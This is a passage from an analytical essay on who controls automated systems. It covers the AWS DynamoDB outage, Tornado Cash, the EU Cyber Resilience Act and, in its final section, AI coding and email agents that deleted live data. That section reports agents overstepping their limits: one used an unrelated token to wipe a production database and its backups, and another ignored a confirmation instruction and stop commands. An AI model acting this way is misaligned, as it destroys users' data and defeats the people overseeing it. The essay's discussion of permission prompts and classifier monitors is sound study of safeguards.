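No runbook contained those two steps. One that did might have saved up to an hour and 49 minutes, the time between the database's return and the start of the fix. The race between the Enactors was hard to foresee, but someone could have asked what would happen to the manager after a long interruption to a database it uses every few minutes. AWS has since promised tests of this recovery.

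A runbook can record what somebody has already worked out, such as whom to call, what to stop first and how to tell that a restart has succeeded. Engineers cannot use it to identify a fault its author never imagined. It also depends on assumptions the author may not have noticed, such as that the Enactor will be running. Bainbridge pointed out that written procedures "cannot cover all the possibilities", so operators have to fill the gaps themselves. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence, and she advised training them in general strategies. "Cut the incoming work, then restart in small batches" is one such strategy, and it would help with many other overloaded systems.

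### Pausing the automation

At 5:38 a.m., AWS finished disabling the Planner and the Enactor in all its regions. DynamoDB had been back for three hours, but Howard's team did not yet know exactly what the race condition was. They knew only that it could occur anywhere at any time.

During this pause, DNS kept giving out the addresses it already held, so customers noticed nothing. The team had designed for this by putting a plan between the two parts, so that if the Planner fails, no new plan appears and the existing addresses stay as they are. Howard recommended that other engineers look for places where their own systems could freeze in the same way.

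However, a frozen directory slowly goes out of date. Neither AWS's summary nor Howard's talk lists the tasks people took over, but with both programs off, an engineer had to make any change to DynamoDB's addresses. Howard said that the team could not necessarily add capacity during the freeze, which didn't matter much because they forecast demand weeks or months ahead. A partial failure would have been harder to handle. When a group of data centres is working poorly but still passes its health checks, AWS normally moves traffic away with a quick DNS update. During the freeze, an engineer would have had to make that update by hand.

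According to Kazuya's transcript, the team had fixed the race condition and checked the fix by 22 October, installed it in a first region by 24 October, and had the automation running again worldwide by 28 October. The transcript is the only source for the last date. AWS's written summary still describes the automation as disabled, so a customer who read only that document would wrongly think it was still off.

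### What it costs to stop something others use

DynamoDB's addresses were missing for two hours and 37 minutes. This affected users as if the service had been withdrawn, though nobody had decided to shut it down, and AWS's summary records the consequences in unusual detail. EC2 took another 11 hours and 25 minutes to recover fully after the addresses were restored.

Clearing queues took much of the extra time. Once the machine manager had recovered, the program that gives new virtual servers their network settings also had a backlog, so servers started up without a working connection. AWS's network load balancers brought some of these servers into use too early. Their health checks then alternated between failing and passing, and the automation kept removing healthy equipment from service and putting it back. At 9:36 a.m. engineers disabled this automatic removal as well, and left it off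 until 2:09 p.m. That brought the healthy machines back, but presumably also left any broken ones in service until a person noticed them.

The outage also affected some customers who had never chosen to depend on northern Virginia. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, could not run queries with one common type of login in any region, because Redshift looked the logins up in Virginia. Customers also could not open support cases. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a program that supplied account details returned incorrect data, which caused the site to lock out legitimate users. The site would have bypassed the program if the program had simply failed. Amazon announced that all AWS services were back to normal by 3:01 p.m. on 20 October, but according to its later summary, engineers were still repairing Redshift clusters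 until 4:05 the next morning.

Customers with copies of their tables in other regions could keep using those copies. InfoQ (2025) reported that the outage revived arguments about spreading systems over several regions or leaving the public cloud, both of which cost money.

Bainbridge distinguished processes that operators can shut down from those they have to stabilise, such as an aircraft in flight. DynamoDB is the second kind, and engineers could stop its DNS automation only because the automation's last output remained in use. In the second failure, the machine manager lost its leases while the database was away, but it collapsed when the database returned and every request arrived at once. A team that plans to stop a system that others depend on has to plan the restart just as carefully, and may have to let users back in gradually.

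### What the engineers could have known

The Planner and the Enactor were ordinary code that their owners could read in full. *Winter storm STELLA*, a 2017 report by SNAFUcatchers, helps explain why this was not enough. It came from a New York workshop, held during the storm, where about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange operator IEX and Ohio State University examined three failures that engineers had caught in time.

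The report argues that nobody sees a running system directly. Engineers see screens and type commands, and infer the rest from a mental model that is always incomplete, differs from their colleagues' models and goes out of date as the software changes. The report's motto, which it credits to the researcher David Woods, is that the accuracy of any one person's model of a system falls rapidly as the system grows more complex. In all three cases, experts discovered during the emergency that parts of their systems depended on each other in unexpected ways. In one, a change intended for a single test server spread to several hundred servers, and the tools for monitoring the damage stopped working because they needed the same software.

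The AWS case supports the part of Woods's rule about engineers' pictures of a system going out of date. After the outage, Howard's team built a formal model, a mathematical description that lets a computer check every state a system can reach. It showed that the original design was correct. Small changes to the code had introduced the race later. Anyone reasoning from the design documents would have had good grounds to conclude that the race could not happen. Howard concluded that a formal model made at the outset might not have helped. The public accounts contain little about what individual engineers believed that night, so they cannot show how far the engineers' pictures differed. Woods's rule is plausible, but the three workshop cases illustrate it without measuring anything.

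The STELLA report also uses the term "strange loop" for a part that depends on the function it provides. The DynamoDB team anticipated one such loop. Other AWS teams keep their locks in DynamoDB, but the Enactor has to work when DynamoDB is down, so the team built its lock out of DNS records. The team missed another loop in the recovery tools that needed a working Enactor.

SNAFUcatchers called weaknesses like the race condition "dark debt". Unlike ordinary technical debt, which is a known shortcut that programmers can see in the code and clean up later, dark debt lies in the interaction between parts. The group says nobody can recognise it until it causes a failure, so there is no specific defence against it.

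That last claim is too strong, because some of these failures could have been found if someone had looked. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* suggested that it seemed easy enough to foresee one Enactor getting well ahead of another. This is a little unfair, since the team had foreseen it and thought it safe, and ordinary tests might run a million times without hitting the right sequence. But formal modelling did find the race within two days of the outage, once the team compared the model with the code in production. Repeating that comparison after each change could have found it earlier. Keeping the model consistent with the code used to take too much work for most teams. Howard thought Amazon Q had made it considerably easier, though the tool also flagged harmless simplifications as errors. SNAFUcatchers' own list of dark debt includes Knight Capital, where a single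 test of Power Peg in 2005 would have revealed the problem.

### The failures that did not happen

AWS's defenders can fairly argue that automation of this kind prevents far more failures than it causes. Hundreds of DynamoDB tables each receive at least half a million requests a second, all day. No realistic number of staff could keep hundreds of thousands of address records correct by hand. They would make mistakes, as Knight's technician did when updating only eight servers. The Enactors had used their lock for years without an outage like this one, and whenever the automation routed traffic around a failed load balancer, customers had no reason to notice.

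The reply is very probably right about the number of failures, although AWS did not include a count of prevented failures in its summary, and one would be hard to produce. It is less convincing about their size, because a typing mistake in one record might affect one load balancer, while a single plan for a whole region can take that region down. Howard himself raised the choice between many small outages and a few large ones.

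The reply also leaves open how fast and how widely the automation should act. Most new plans only added capacity or shifted bulk traffic, and could have taken hours without harm. Howard said that with fewer plans, no one would ever have discovered the race condition. His team considered a slow lane for routine changes and a fast one for emergencies, but an emergency lane that engineers seldom use may not work when they need it. The team is also dividing DynamoDB into separate cells, each with its own DNS management, so that one bad update cannot reach every customer in a region.

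Bainbridge never argued for going back to manual control, so she would not have disagreed with the defenders. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training. If automation prevents nearly all of DynamoDB's failures, its engineers will get very little practice at handling the rest unless AWS pays for it.

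## Tornado Cash and the EU's legal steward: software without an owner

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum network that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Its developers uploaded the first of them in 2019, and a year later gave up the power to change or remove the most important ones. After that, they could not stop these core programs, whereas AWS's engineers could switch off their own automation within hours. US government sanctions did not stop the programs either.

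An American appeals court decided in 2024 that nobody can own Tornado Cash's core programs. Courts in New York and the Netherlands have tried two of the people who made them. Whether anyone can own a program is a separate question from whether its makers are liable for its use, and courts have answered the two differently for Tornado Cash.

### How the mixer works

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger copied across thousands of computers. Its currency is ether. Anyone can look up a payment and see the amount and the addresses of the sender and recipient. The addresses carry no names, but someone who connects an address to a person can trace that person's other payments. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), the appeals court's ruling on Tornado Cash, describes several people with honest reasons to avoid being traced. One wanted to donate to Ukraine's war effort without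 attracting Russian hackers. Another had learned that someone had linked his cryptocurrency dealings to his physical address.

A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger. It has its own address, can hold money, and runs when a user sends it a transaction and pays the network's fee. A person or group can change a mutable smart contract, but nobody can alter an immutable one or take it off the ledger. Developers can make a mutable contract immutable, but they can't reverse that step.

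Tornado Cash is built around "pool" contracts, each of which handles one currency and one fixed amount. A user who wants to move 100 ether without leaving a trail sends it to the 100-ether pool and receives a secret key. Later she gives the key to the contract, which checks it and pays 100 ether to a new address of her choice. Everyone can see the withdrawal, but because all deposits are the same size, the amount doesn't reveal which deposit it came from. The link is obvious if she is the pool's only user, but it becomes harder to find as more people use the pool, and with thousands of users the ledger is of little help.

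The new address also needs ether to pay the withdrawal fee, and sending some there beforehand would leave a trail. She can instead use a relayer, a third party who pays the fee and takes a cut of the withdrawal but never holds her money.

A pool is an unusual kind of persistent process because it does nothing until someone calls it. A customer starts each deposit and withdrawal, and the pool neither has nor needs an operator.

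### The power the developers gave up

At first the developers, who included Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev, could update the pools. In 2020 they announced a "trusted setup ceremony" to end that control. More than 1,100 people took part, and at least 20 contracts, including the pools, became immutable.

This benefited users. Anyone who puts money into a changeable pool has to trust that the developers won't rewrite it and take the money, and that no thief or government will force them to. An immutable pool removes that risk, but it also prevents anyone from turning away a thief's deposit.

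People could still change the parts around the pools.

| Part | What it does | Can anyone change or withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool contracts | Take deposits and pay them out | No |
| Relayers | Pay withdrawal fees in return for a cut | Yes, the third parties who run them |
| Relayer registry | Lists the relayers and collects a fee from most of their transactions | Yes, it is a mutable contract |
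| Governance contract | Holds the tokens that people lock up in order to vote | Yes, it is a mutable contract |
| Website | Gives users a convenient way to reach the pools | Yes, whoever hosts it |

After the ceremony the developers set up a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a body whose members vote with tokens. Most token holders never registered to vote. Those who did could approve new projects and change some optional features, and they received the registry's fees, but they had no power over the pools.

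Tornado Cash's code is public, and a competent programmer can work out exactly what a pool will do with a key. But a programmer who finds a fault in a pool, or knows that a deposit came from a theft, can only warn people. Knight's engineers could have found the fault in Power Peg by reading the code, and then deleted it. Nobody on the wholesaler's purchasing team can explain its agent, but the team can revoke the agent's credentials. Better documentation can therefore help people understand a system, but it does not give them control over it.

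### Can anyone own the pools?

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, added Tornado Cash to its list of blocked persons, which prohibited dealings with it under US law. OFAC said it did this because the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation, had used the mixer to launder stolen cryptocurrency. The listing covered the website, an address for donations and 37 smart contracts. Three months later OFAC replaced that listing with one covering 53 Ethereum addresses.

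Official estimates of the dirty money vary widely, presumably because they count different things. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports two figures: more than $7 billion since 2019, from the American authorities, and $2.2 billion, from a Dutch court. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York gives a figure of more than $1 billion in *Tornado Cash Founder Roman Storm Knowingly Operated a Money Transmitting Business*.

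The sanctions mainly affected law-abiding users, who had to apply for a licence to retrieve their own deposits, while the North Koreans could go on withdrawing theirs. Anyone could also send ether through Tornado Cash to a stranger, who could not refuse it and might break the law without knowing.

Six users sued and lost in the district court. It held that the contracts were property and that the DAO had an interest in them because it profited from the mixing. On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision. The sanctions law, which dates from 1977, lets the president block "property" in which a foreign national has an interest. Willett reasoned as follows:

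- Property, in its ordinary meaning, is something that a person can own.
- Ownership requires at least some control, and one of its most essential parts is the right to exclude others.
- Nobody can exclude anyone from the pools, or change them or remove them.
- The pools are therefore not property, and OFAC had no power to block them.

OFAC also relied on its own regulations, which define property to include "contracts" and "services". Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and that a person who uses a pool deals only with code. The district court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes an offer to anyone, but a vending machine has an owner who can restock, unplug or destroy it. Willett held that a service involves human effort, so the pools are tools that people use to provide a service.

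The argument is convincing for the pools. Of the eleven incidents of ownership on Honoré's list, only use is left, and everyone has it. The money in the pools is different, since each depositor holds the key to their own share. The argument is weaker for the surrounding contracts, because some token holders earned fees when people used relayers to withdraw from the pools. Willett replied that those fees came from a separate, optional contract, and that OFAC had not shown that any foreign national received them. He left open whether Tornado Cash counts as an "entity". He readily accepted that his reading puts some dangerous technology beyond the reach of sanctions, and said that changing the law was up to Congress.

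The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025.

The ruling protects fewer projects than its language might suggest. The law firm BCLP noted that many DAOs keep some control over their services, and that Willett's reasoning would not seem to apply to them. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* points out that some legislation requires DAOs to use contracts they can upgrade, but that this ability may also expose the contracts to sanctions. A team that can still fix its mistakes is therefore worse off in this respect than one that has given up the ability.

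### Can the makers be liable?

Willett's ruling concerned a listing by OFAC and did not decide whether the developers had committed crimes. Prosecutors in New York had charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023. Storm faced three charges, for conspiring to launder money, to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business and to violate sanctions. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) wrote that the case raised the question of whether the creators of such technology can be criminally liable for what other people do with it.

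Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to dismiss the case, and she refused. Coin Center, an advocacy group that had filed a brief supporting dismissal, complained that she explained her reasons in a conference call and did not intend to publish a full written ruling. This left other developers with little guidance.

After a four-week trial, the jury found Storm guilty on 6 August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed business, for which he faces up to five years in prison. According to DeFi Education Fund's *Rule 29 and Rule 33 Motions*, the jurors could not agree on the other two charges, so Failla declared a mistrial on those. Storm then asked her to acquit him of the charge the jury had convicted him on.

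At a hearing in April 2026, Failla asked a prosecutor whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime. He said no. She asked whether maintaining it was, and he suggested that it could be. "You were better off before you started talking," she replied, though Crypto Valley Journal reports that she also warned both sides not to read too much into her questions. Storm's lawyer argued that knowing about misuse does not prove criminal intent, and relied on the Supreme Court's recent copyright ruling in Cox v. Sony. The prosecutors answered that Storm had not only written code but also deployed, maintained and updated Tornado Cash, and had collected millions in fees while he knew that sanctioned hackers were using it.

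The prosecutors' argument is strongest for the parts that people could still change. After 2020 Storm could not have kept the Lazarus Group out of the pools, but whoever ran the website could have restricted access to it, and whoever maintained the software around the pools could have stopped. This argument is consistent with Willett's position, because a person can be responsible for continuing work on one part of a system even if nobody can own another part. The argument is harder to defend if it extends to users. According to Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, one prosecutor implied that people whose money Tornado Cash had mixed with criminal funds might be liable too, which could include the man who donated to Ukraine.

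Matthew Galeotti, a Justice Department official, said after the verdict that writing code without malicious intent is not a crime, and that the department would no longer authorise new prosecutions over truly decentralised software that merely automates transactions between users. The department's New York prosecutors nevertheless asked for an October 2026 retrial of Storm on the two undecided charges. On 25 August Failla moved the retrial to 26 April 2027, as The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reported. She had still not ruled on Storm's request for acquittal.

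The Dutch court went further when it convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. The judge called Tornado Cash "by its nature and design, a tool intended for criminals". On that view, the design itself counts against the developer, however little he does afterwards. The New York prosecutors rely more on maintenance and fees, so under their approach a developer takes less risk if he publishes a program and never touches it again. The American sanctions ruling creates a similar incentive. Neither the Dutch nor the New York approach lets a court stop the pools, which would keep paying out even if all three developers were in prison.

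### The DAO, 2016: changing the ledger instead of the contract

The people who run Ethereum once acted together to cancel the effects of an immutable contract, so Willett's claim that nobody can interfere with one needs qualifying. The DAO, an earlier project unrelated to Tornado Cash, was an investment fund made of smart contracts. In the spring of 2016, investors put in about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million, and were to vote on how to spend it.

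Because of a mistake in the code, the contract sent an investor's withdrawal before it reduced the investor's balance. On 17 June someone used a program that started another withdrawal each time a payment arrived, and took about 3.6 million ether, worth around $50 million. Under The DAO's rules, this money had to stay in a separate contract for several weeks before the attacker could spend it.

Nobody could repair The DAO's code, so Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the software that maintains the ledger, with a one-off exception that moved The DAO's ether to a contract where investors could reclaim it. They held an informal vote, weighted by each voter's ether holdings. About 87 per cent of the vote was in favour, but the voters held only around 5 per cent of all ether.

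The vote was not binding, so each person who ran one of the network's computers had to decide whether to install the new version. Most did, and the change took effect on 20 July 2016. A minority refused, arguing that people who can rewrite a ledger for a good cause can also do it for a bad one. They continued the old ledger as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the money.

This was a kind of off switch, but using it required most of the network to agree and split the network in two. The circumstances were also unusually favourable. The DAO held about a seventh of all ether, everyone knew which ether the attacker had taken, and the attacker could not move it for weeks. In the Tornado Cash pools, honest and stolen deposits look the same, so a ledger change that emptied a pool would also have to account for innocent depositors.

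The episode shows that a contract is immutable only while the people who run the network accept it. Willett's legal conclusion survives because no single person or company has the power to change the pools. The people who run the network may be able to change them collectively, but that does not make any of them the owner.

### The EU's open-source software steward

No law obliged Ethereum's developers to rescue The DAO's investors. The EU has since imposed legal duties on some organisations that look after software without selling it and cannot control the copies others make.

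The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software on the EU market. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, the person or company that markets a product under its own name. Free and open-source software fits this scheme badly, since anyone may copy, change and redistribute the code, and often nobody is selling it. A foundation might maintain a component that thousands of companies build into their products. The Act calls such a body an "open-source software steward". To qualify, it must:

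- be a legal person, such as a foundation or a company, and not the product's manufacturer;
- have the purpose of giving systematic and sustained support to the development of specific open-source products that are intended for commercial activities;
- ensure that those products remain viable.

Support can mean hosting the code, running the platform where developers collaborate, or steering development. Companies as well as charities can qualify as stewards of software that they publish but do not make money from.

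Article 24 gives stewards three duties, which are considerably lighter than a manufacturer's. A steward must adopt and document a cybersecurity policy that encourages developers to write secure code, deal with vulnerabilities (weaknesses an attacker could exploit) and share what they learn about them. It must cooperate with the national authorities that enforce the Act, and show them the policy on a reasoned request. It must report certain problems, such as a vulnerability attackers are already exploiting, to the extent that it is involved in developing the product.

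| | Manufacturer | Steward |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Must assess the risks and build the product to the Act's requirements | Must have a policy that encourages it |
| Vulnerabilities | Must handle them throughout the support period, including those in other people's components | Must have a policy that encourages developers to handle them |
| Reporting | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | The same, but only as far as it helps to develop the product or provides the systems affected |
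| CE marking, the EU's sign of conformity | Must attach it | May not attach it |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover | None |

The last row was in doubt until July 2025. The European Union's *Article 64 Penalties* (2024) sets the heaviest fines in its second paragraph, which covers breaches of the reporting duties, among others. The exemption for stewards originally began at the third paragraph, so a steward that failed to report could arguably have faced the heaviest fine. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) extended the exemption to the second paragraph. Authorities can still order a steward to correct a failure.

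Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The copy of the text in *Art. 24 CRA*, from the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives the later date for Article 24. Because that article extends the reporting duties to stewards, a literal reading would start stewards' reporting duties in December 2027 too.

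### Whether the lighter duties leave a gap

Stewards arguably deserve gentler treatment because they have little control and usually earn nothing from the product. A foundation can publish a correction, but it can't install that correction on other people's machines and may not know who those people are. Large fines might also persuade foundations to stop supporting software, which would make the software less secure. The Act places the heavier burden on the company that sells the finished product, which has to check the free components it uses, fix any vulnerabilities it finds in them, and tell their maintainers.

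This works well when there is a manufacturer. A hospital that downloads a free program and runs it directly may not have one. It may not have a steward either, because a steward must be a legal person in the Act's sense, and an individual volunteer is not. Article 24 also does not require a steward to continue. An organisation that withdraws its support stops meeting the definition and does not have to find a successor.

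The Act regulates existing stewards but does not provide one for software that nobody looks after. This is a larger problem than the lack of fines. Without fines, a steward may be tempted to write a policy and do nothing more, but the threat of fines did not prevent superficial work at Knight either.

Tornado Cash is a hard case for the Act because no foundation or company is clearly responsible for the pools. Even a willing steward could do little to meet the duty to deal with vulnerabilities, because no one can replace faulty code in an existing pool. If someone found a flaw, the developers could publish a corrected pool and ask everyone to move their money, but the old pool would still accept deposits.

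## Coding agents that deleted live data: who chose the permissions

Between December 2025 and April 2026, three AI agents began deleting live data. Two were coding agents, which write and run software for a programmer, and the third sorted email. Unlike a Tornado Cash pool, which nobody can change, these agents had permissions that people could have narrowed. Their users had chosen only some of those permissions, and colleagues, a cloud provider and the agents' makers had set the rest.

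### Three deletions

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, failed in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the outage and said it lasted 13 hours, according to Briefly's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

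Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change. But according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, it was running with the permissions of the engineer who used it, and somebody's error had made those broader than expected. The deletion would have been stopped by a narrower role, or by a system that required everyone with that role to get a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers depend on.

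On 24 April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a start-up whose software car rental companies use to run their business. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. According to a post on Bubbles that retells the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway. It searched for a token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Someone had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting live volumes and did not ask for confirmation. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so the agent deleted those too.

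The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that PocketOS had not realised the token allowed the deletion, and that the company eventually got its data back. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the outage at 30 hours. Railway had decided what a token could do, and PocketOS had left one where an agent could read it. Railway could have prevented the loss by limiting the token to domains or by requiring a confirmation that only a person could give. A recent backup stored elsewhere would have made the deletion much less serious.

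The third agent, the open-source OpenClaw, belonged to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she had tried it on a test inbox for weeks and came to trust it because it worked well. In February 2026 she let it work on her real inbox and told it to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting emails without asking.

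A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets long, the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary. Yue said that her instruction got lost in this step, known as context compaction, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). She sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent carried on until she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and ended every process. How much she lost is unclear. *Incident 1542* mentions only an attempt to delete, whereas IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes Yue telling the agent that it had been deleting her emails. Yue herself had given the agent permission to delete emails. Permission to read and label them would probably have been enough for a first week, and she could have stopped the agent from her phone if she had had a button that ended the process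 instead of sending another message.

"Confirm before acting" was an instruction, and the PocketOS agent had instructions too. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions. The Verge advised some caution about details from the chatbot, since a model can produce a plausible confession whether or not it is accurate. But if the rules existed, they did not stop the agent. A model reads such rules, often from an instruction file, along with the rest of its input. It usually follows them, but nothing forces it to. Permissions are different because a separate program enforces them and refuses forbidden commands whatever the model produces.

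### Settings that nobody changes

Permissions often begin as configuration defaults, and whoever picks a default gains influence over how people use the software. *Influencing Software Usage* (1998) cites a figure from Netscape, the maker of a popular web browser, that 40 per cent of visitors to its website were there because they had never changed the browser's default home page.

Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, measured the same habit among professional administrators. They had the settings of every customer using one version of a commercial storage system, which had many thousands of customers. Of the system's 412 settings, 25 had each been changed by more than half of the customers, and 223 had each been changed by fewer than one in a hundred. Smaller samples from the web server Apache and the database MySQL showed a similar pattern.

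People often leave a default alone because it suits them, but sometimes they keep one that they need to change. Xu and colleagues also examined 207 configuration errors that the storage company's customers had reported, and 94 came from keeping such a default. In a case from Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, the default stored files in a temporary folder that the machines emptied when they restarted. Users who had kept that default lost data on a dozen machines.

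Users may also credit a default with more thought than went into it. UIE's *Do users change their settings* (2011) describes a Microsoft program with autosave off by default. Nobody had told the person filling in the settings what they should be, and the zero for autosave happened to mean "off". Users assumed that Microsoft had considered the setting carefully.

The evidence for these claims about defaults is patchier than their popularity suggests. *SoK* (2024), a review of research on secure defaults, found that robust data supported few of the claims about how people treat them, and cited a study in which people often changed the defaults on their wireless networks. UIE found that one group, programmers and designers, almost always changed its settings. They had often altered more than 40 per cent of the program's options, and some had altered as many as 80 per cent. Programmers are also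 the main users of coding agents.

Many users have loosened their coding agents' permission settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. By the summer of 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62 per cent of users had at some time bypassed these checks or told the program to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

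Xu and colleagues offer a likely reason. They found that administrators were much more willing to change a setting whose effect they could see than one that governed the software's internal workings. Permission prompts interrupt users dozens of times a day, so turning them off brings immediate relief, but a token's reach is invisible until something uses it. By that logic, people are most likely to keep the defaults in places they don't look, such as the file where Cursor found PocketOS's token.

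### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic has published the best available figures on how people supervise a coding agent, though they cover only its own products. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared newer and more experienced users of Claude Code, at a time when the program still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

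Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience, moving from checking each step beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but someone who approves every command can refuse it at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. Part of the increase in interruptions may therefore be objections that users would previously have made by refusing a command. Not all interruptions concern safety, either. In 17 per cent of them the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone. The researchers did not measure how often an interruption came before the damage.

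Step-by-step approval is also a weak safeguard. Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show whether users would catch a dangerous one. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

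Anthropic tested the same commands on auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers caught six that it missed, so adding human approval to the classifier would have helped very little in this experiment.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Enterprise customers and those using the model through its API or a cloud provider initially had to opt in. On 22 October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Users who had already set a default kept it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a mode with automatic review, called Auto-review, and another called Full Access. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Says Access-Control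 Failures, Not AI Autonomy, Behind AWS AI-Linked Outages*.

Anthropic sells the product it tested, and its testers worked on strangers' code with nothing of their own at risk. Someone who owns a live database might read the prompts more carefully. The classifier also performs worse on real cases. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, reports that an earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in employees' sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises people to check high-stakes changes to production themselves.

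That advice would not have saved PocketOS, whose agent was supposed to be working in staging. The classifier might have, because Anthropic designed it to block, among other things, an agent that hits a login error and starts searching files for other tokens, which is almost exactly what Crane described a month later. But the classifier is part of Claude Code, and PocketOS was using Anthropic's model inside another company's product, so the checks did not necessarily come with the model.

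### A stop that comes too late

Approval at least lets a person decide before the agent acts. Interruption works only if the person is faster than the agent, which is impossible for some acts. In the following comparison, the nine seconds taken to delete the PocketOS database is a reported figure, and all the other figures are invented. The inbox holds 3,000 emails, and the agent deletes two a second.

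| | Database | Inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Time the agent needs to delete everything | 9 seconds | 25 minutes |
| A person notices that something is wrong | After 30 seconds | After 30 seconds |
| The person first tries to stop the agent | After 4 minutes 30 seconds | After 40 seconds, by phone |
| A stop takes effect | After 5 minutes, when the person revokes the token | After 2 minutes 15 seconds, at the computer |
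| Lost by then | Everything | 270 emails |

If the first command from the phone had worked, the inbox's owner would have lost 80 emails instead of 270. Knight Capital's losses also grew over time, so even a late stop was useful. Reacting faster would not have saved the database, because the first sign of trouble was that it had stopped responding, and by then it had been gone for 21 seconds. Anthropic reports that the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, long enough for five such deletions.

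The alternative is to delay the deletion. If Railway waited a day before destroying a volume, the person in the table would have plenty of time. Railway has since introduced a delay, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The delay has to be longer than people take to notice the deletion. Crane realised almost at once that something serious had happened, but his customers discovered on a Saturday morning that their bookings had disappeared, Adevărul's *Inteligența artificială scapă de sub control în companii* reported. The provider should also take the volume out of use immediately, because if it keeps working during the delay, nobody will notice the deletion until the delay is over.

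A delay does little to help with something like a leaked password, so some people want other programs to stop the agents. James Campbell of the security company Darktrace told Adevărul that only automation can react fast enough to an agent. Min and Borch had reached a similar view about trading firms.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In Anthropic's study, Claude classified 0.8 per cent of nearly a million sampled actions as irreversible. But it judged each action without seeing the surrounding systems, and the PocketOS case shows how much can depend on them. A deleted volume can be restored if the backups are stored elsewhere, but the delete command doesn't show where they are.

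### User error

The day after the Financial Times published its report, Amazon responded that the interruption was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon added that the interruption had affected one service in one of 39 regions, that no customer had enquired about it, and that a second AWS outage described in the report had never happened. *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, replied that Amazon had confirmed the core of the story while appearing to deny it. According to the post, engineers had asked an agent to fix a bug, and the agent had deleted the environment instead.

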